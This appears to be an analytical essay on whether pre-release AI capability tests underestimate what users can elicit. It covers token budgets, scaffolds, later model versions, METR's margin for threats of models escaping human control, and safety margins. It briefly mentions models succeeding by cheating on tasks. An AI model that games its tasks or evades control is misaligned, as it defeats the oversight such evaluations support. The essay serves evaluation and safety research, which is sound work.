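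AISI also converted its results into time horizons, meaning the length of hacking task on which a model succeeds 80% of the time. For the strongest models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthened the horizon from about 2 hours to 14 hours. AISI had earlier estimated that horizons at the smaller budget doubled every 4.7 months. At that rate, a sevenfold increase equals about 13 months of progress. The 14-hour figure is probably an extrapolation, since AISI reported in May that its longest task of this kind took 12 hours.

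A developer that tests with 2.5 million tokens must rely on its margin to cover this sevenfold gain, which a test with 50 million tokens would already include. The token budget also affects forecasts. AISI found that, among models from the past year, horizons grew about 60% more steeply at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. A margin for growth that looks sufficient in tests with few tokens could therefore be too small for users who use more.

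### Better scaffolds and newer versions

Scaffolds have produced some of the largest gains on a fixed model, such as GPT-4 Turbo's rise from 5% to 71% in exploiting software flaws. Such gains show how much capability a weak test can miss, but not how far users could improve on the result of a strong test.

Zhong and colleagues' work on long documents comes closer to measuring that. Their checklist method added more than 5 points to GPT-5.1's score, while twelve established techniques had added less than one, so a tester who had tried all twelve would still have missed most of the gain.

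A newer scaffold can also perform worse. In November 2025, METR estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes in METR's own scaffold and less than an hour in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. The task sets differed slightly, and METR suspects that OpenAI designed Codex for a different way of working. A developer that tests only in its own product's scaffold could therefore underestimate the model.

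Developers also keep training models after the first test. The first version of Claude Mythos Preview that AISI tested completed the cyber range The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* reports that a newer version completed it in 6 of 10 a month later. With so few attempts, chance could easily explain that difference. But the newer version completed Cooling Tower, a range the first version had failed to complete, in 3 of 10 attempts. Anthropic gave this version to partners under the same name, so a test result for "Mythos Preview" could be out of date within weeks.

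### A margin for six months of progress

METR's report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max includes a numerical allowance for later progress. METR wanted to know whether OpenAI could develop a model over the next six months that could speed up AI research more than tenfold, or survive and acquire resources outside human control. It defined a model's time horizon as the length of software task the model succeeds at half the time.

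The measured horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes had a 95% range from 75 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. METR repeatedly resampled its data to get a range of plausible horizons and growth rates, and allowed for the possibility that OpenAI had an equally capable model internally before the release. It took the 97.5th percentile of the resulting projections as its worst case, which was 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026, about five times the measured horizon. METR thought other reasonable projections would also stay below 20 hours, which it considered too short for either danger.

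METR also looked for signs of weak elicitation. It allowed 32 million tokens per attempt, but tokens beyond 5 million brought only a modest benefit. Removing seven faulty tasks raised the horizon to 3 hours 28 minutes, and counting successful cheating gave 3 hours 50 minutes. Neither change affected METR's conclusion. OpenAI assured METR that it had shared any technique known to improve performance drastically, though METR could not verify this.

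The fivefold allowance depends on progress following the earlier trend, and METR said it could not rule out a sudden break from that trend. In May 2026, AISI reported that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had significantly outperformed AISI's own trend for hacking. This shows that a forecast can leave too small a margin even when the original test was sound, though it does not show that METR's forecast failed, because METR measured software tasks.

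METR has continued to test new models, including Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* also proposes examining whether a company's internal agents could cause serious harm undetected. That evidence matters more when tests can no longer rule out a dangerous ability, since the remaining question is how well the company could stop a model from using it.

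### Can testers anticipate what users will do?

People who trust pre-release tests argue that testers need to outdo only the people likely to misuse a model. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* gives the example of 100 full-time contractors standing in for lone terrorists, whom they probably outnumber and exceed in skill. But most people who improve AI systems have no harmful purpose, and attackers can copy what they publish. Redwood Research accepts that no test team can stand in for the whole machine learning research community.

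Testers' main advantages over ordinary users are access to unrestricted versions of the model and the option to train it further. These advantages help most when refusals or poor training are hiding an ability, and less when the ability depends on a scaffold that nobody has invented yet.

Optimists also argue that a serious effort without much improvement is evidence that others will not do much better. METR considers a month of work by an AI developer's team moderately good evidence that nobody else will get huge gains without a large effort, and its own 8-point gain fits this view. But the team may be unlucky and miss a simple trick, and METR acknowledges that if another team tried 100 strategies, one of them might greatly improve the model within a week. If each strategy independently had a 2% chance of producing a large gain, a team that tried 10 would have an 18% chance of finding at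 least one that worked, while a community that tried 100 would have an 87% chance.

The optimists must also assume that a test remains valid until the next one. Sceptics reply that users benefit from research published after the test. Redwood Research answers that testers can read the same research and repeat their tests with the new methods. Retesting works well against attackers who rely on published techniques, provided that the developer keeps the weights secure and retests before a new technique spreads. It does not help once people have downloaded the model.

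The evidence favours the optimists more for a hosted model that strong testers examine repeatedly than for a model tested once and then released for download. The largest gains from tokens and scaffolds were measured against limited tests, and testers could have obtained many of them by spending more. But Zhong and colleagues showed that a new technique can still add several points after a wide search, and METR's experiment was too imprecise to rule out gains larger than a small margin.

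### Forecasts, retests and larger margins

AISI is developing ways to predict performance at high token budgets from cheaper runs, which could reduce the cost of thorough tests. If a model scored 30% at 5 million tokens and 35% at 10 million, and each further doubling added 5 points, it would score about 47% at 50 million. This forecast would be too high if the gains levelled off sooner and too low if someone found a better scaffold. Comparing earlier projections with later performance, as METR proposes, would show which error is more common.

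Retesting can detect gains that nobody forecast. Davidson and colleagues add that developers can monitor how customers use a model and restrict risky improvements. A company that does this reliably needs a smaller margin, because the margin only has to cover the gains that could appear before the company notices and responds.

Larger margins provide protection without relying on a quick response. Davidson and colleagues suggest lowering the number of tasks a model must pass, or how often it must succeed on each task, to trigger safeguards. But safeguards would then burden many models that are not dangerous. With ninefold yearly growth in effective compute, a 20-fold margin would trigger safeguards about 16 months before a model reached the capability threshold, and an 80-fold margin about two years before. Filters could block legitimate research throughout that time. If later gains were small,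 users would have faced these restrictions for little benefit.

Under METR's proposal, a developer whose model crosses a very cautious line would often pause and build a more accurate test, instead of immediately taking expensive measures against a risk that may not exist. A wide margin would then cause a delay of weeks or months, and only models that also failed the better test would need the full safeguards. But a developer under commercial pressure could design the new test to produce the result it wants, METR warns. METR therefore calls for independent experts to examine the test and its results.
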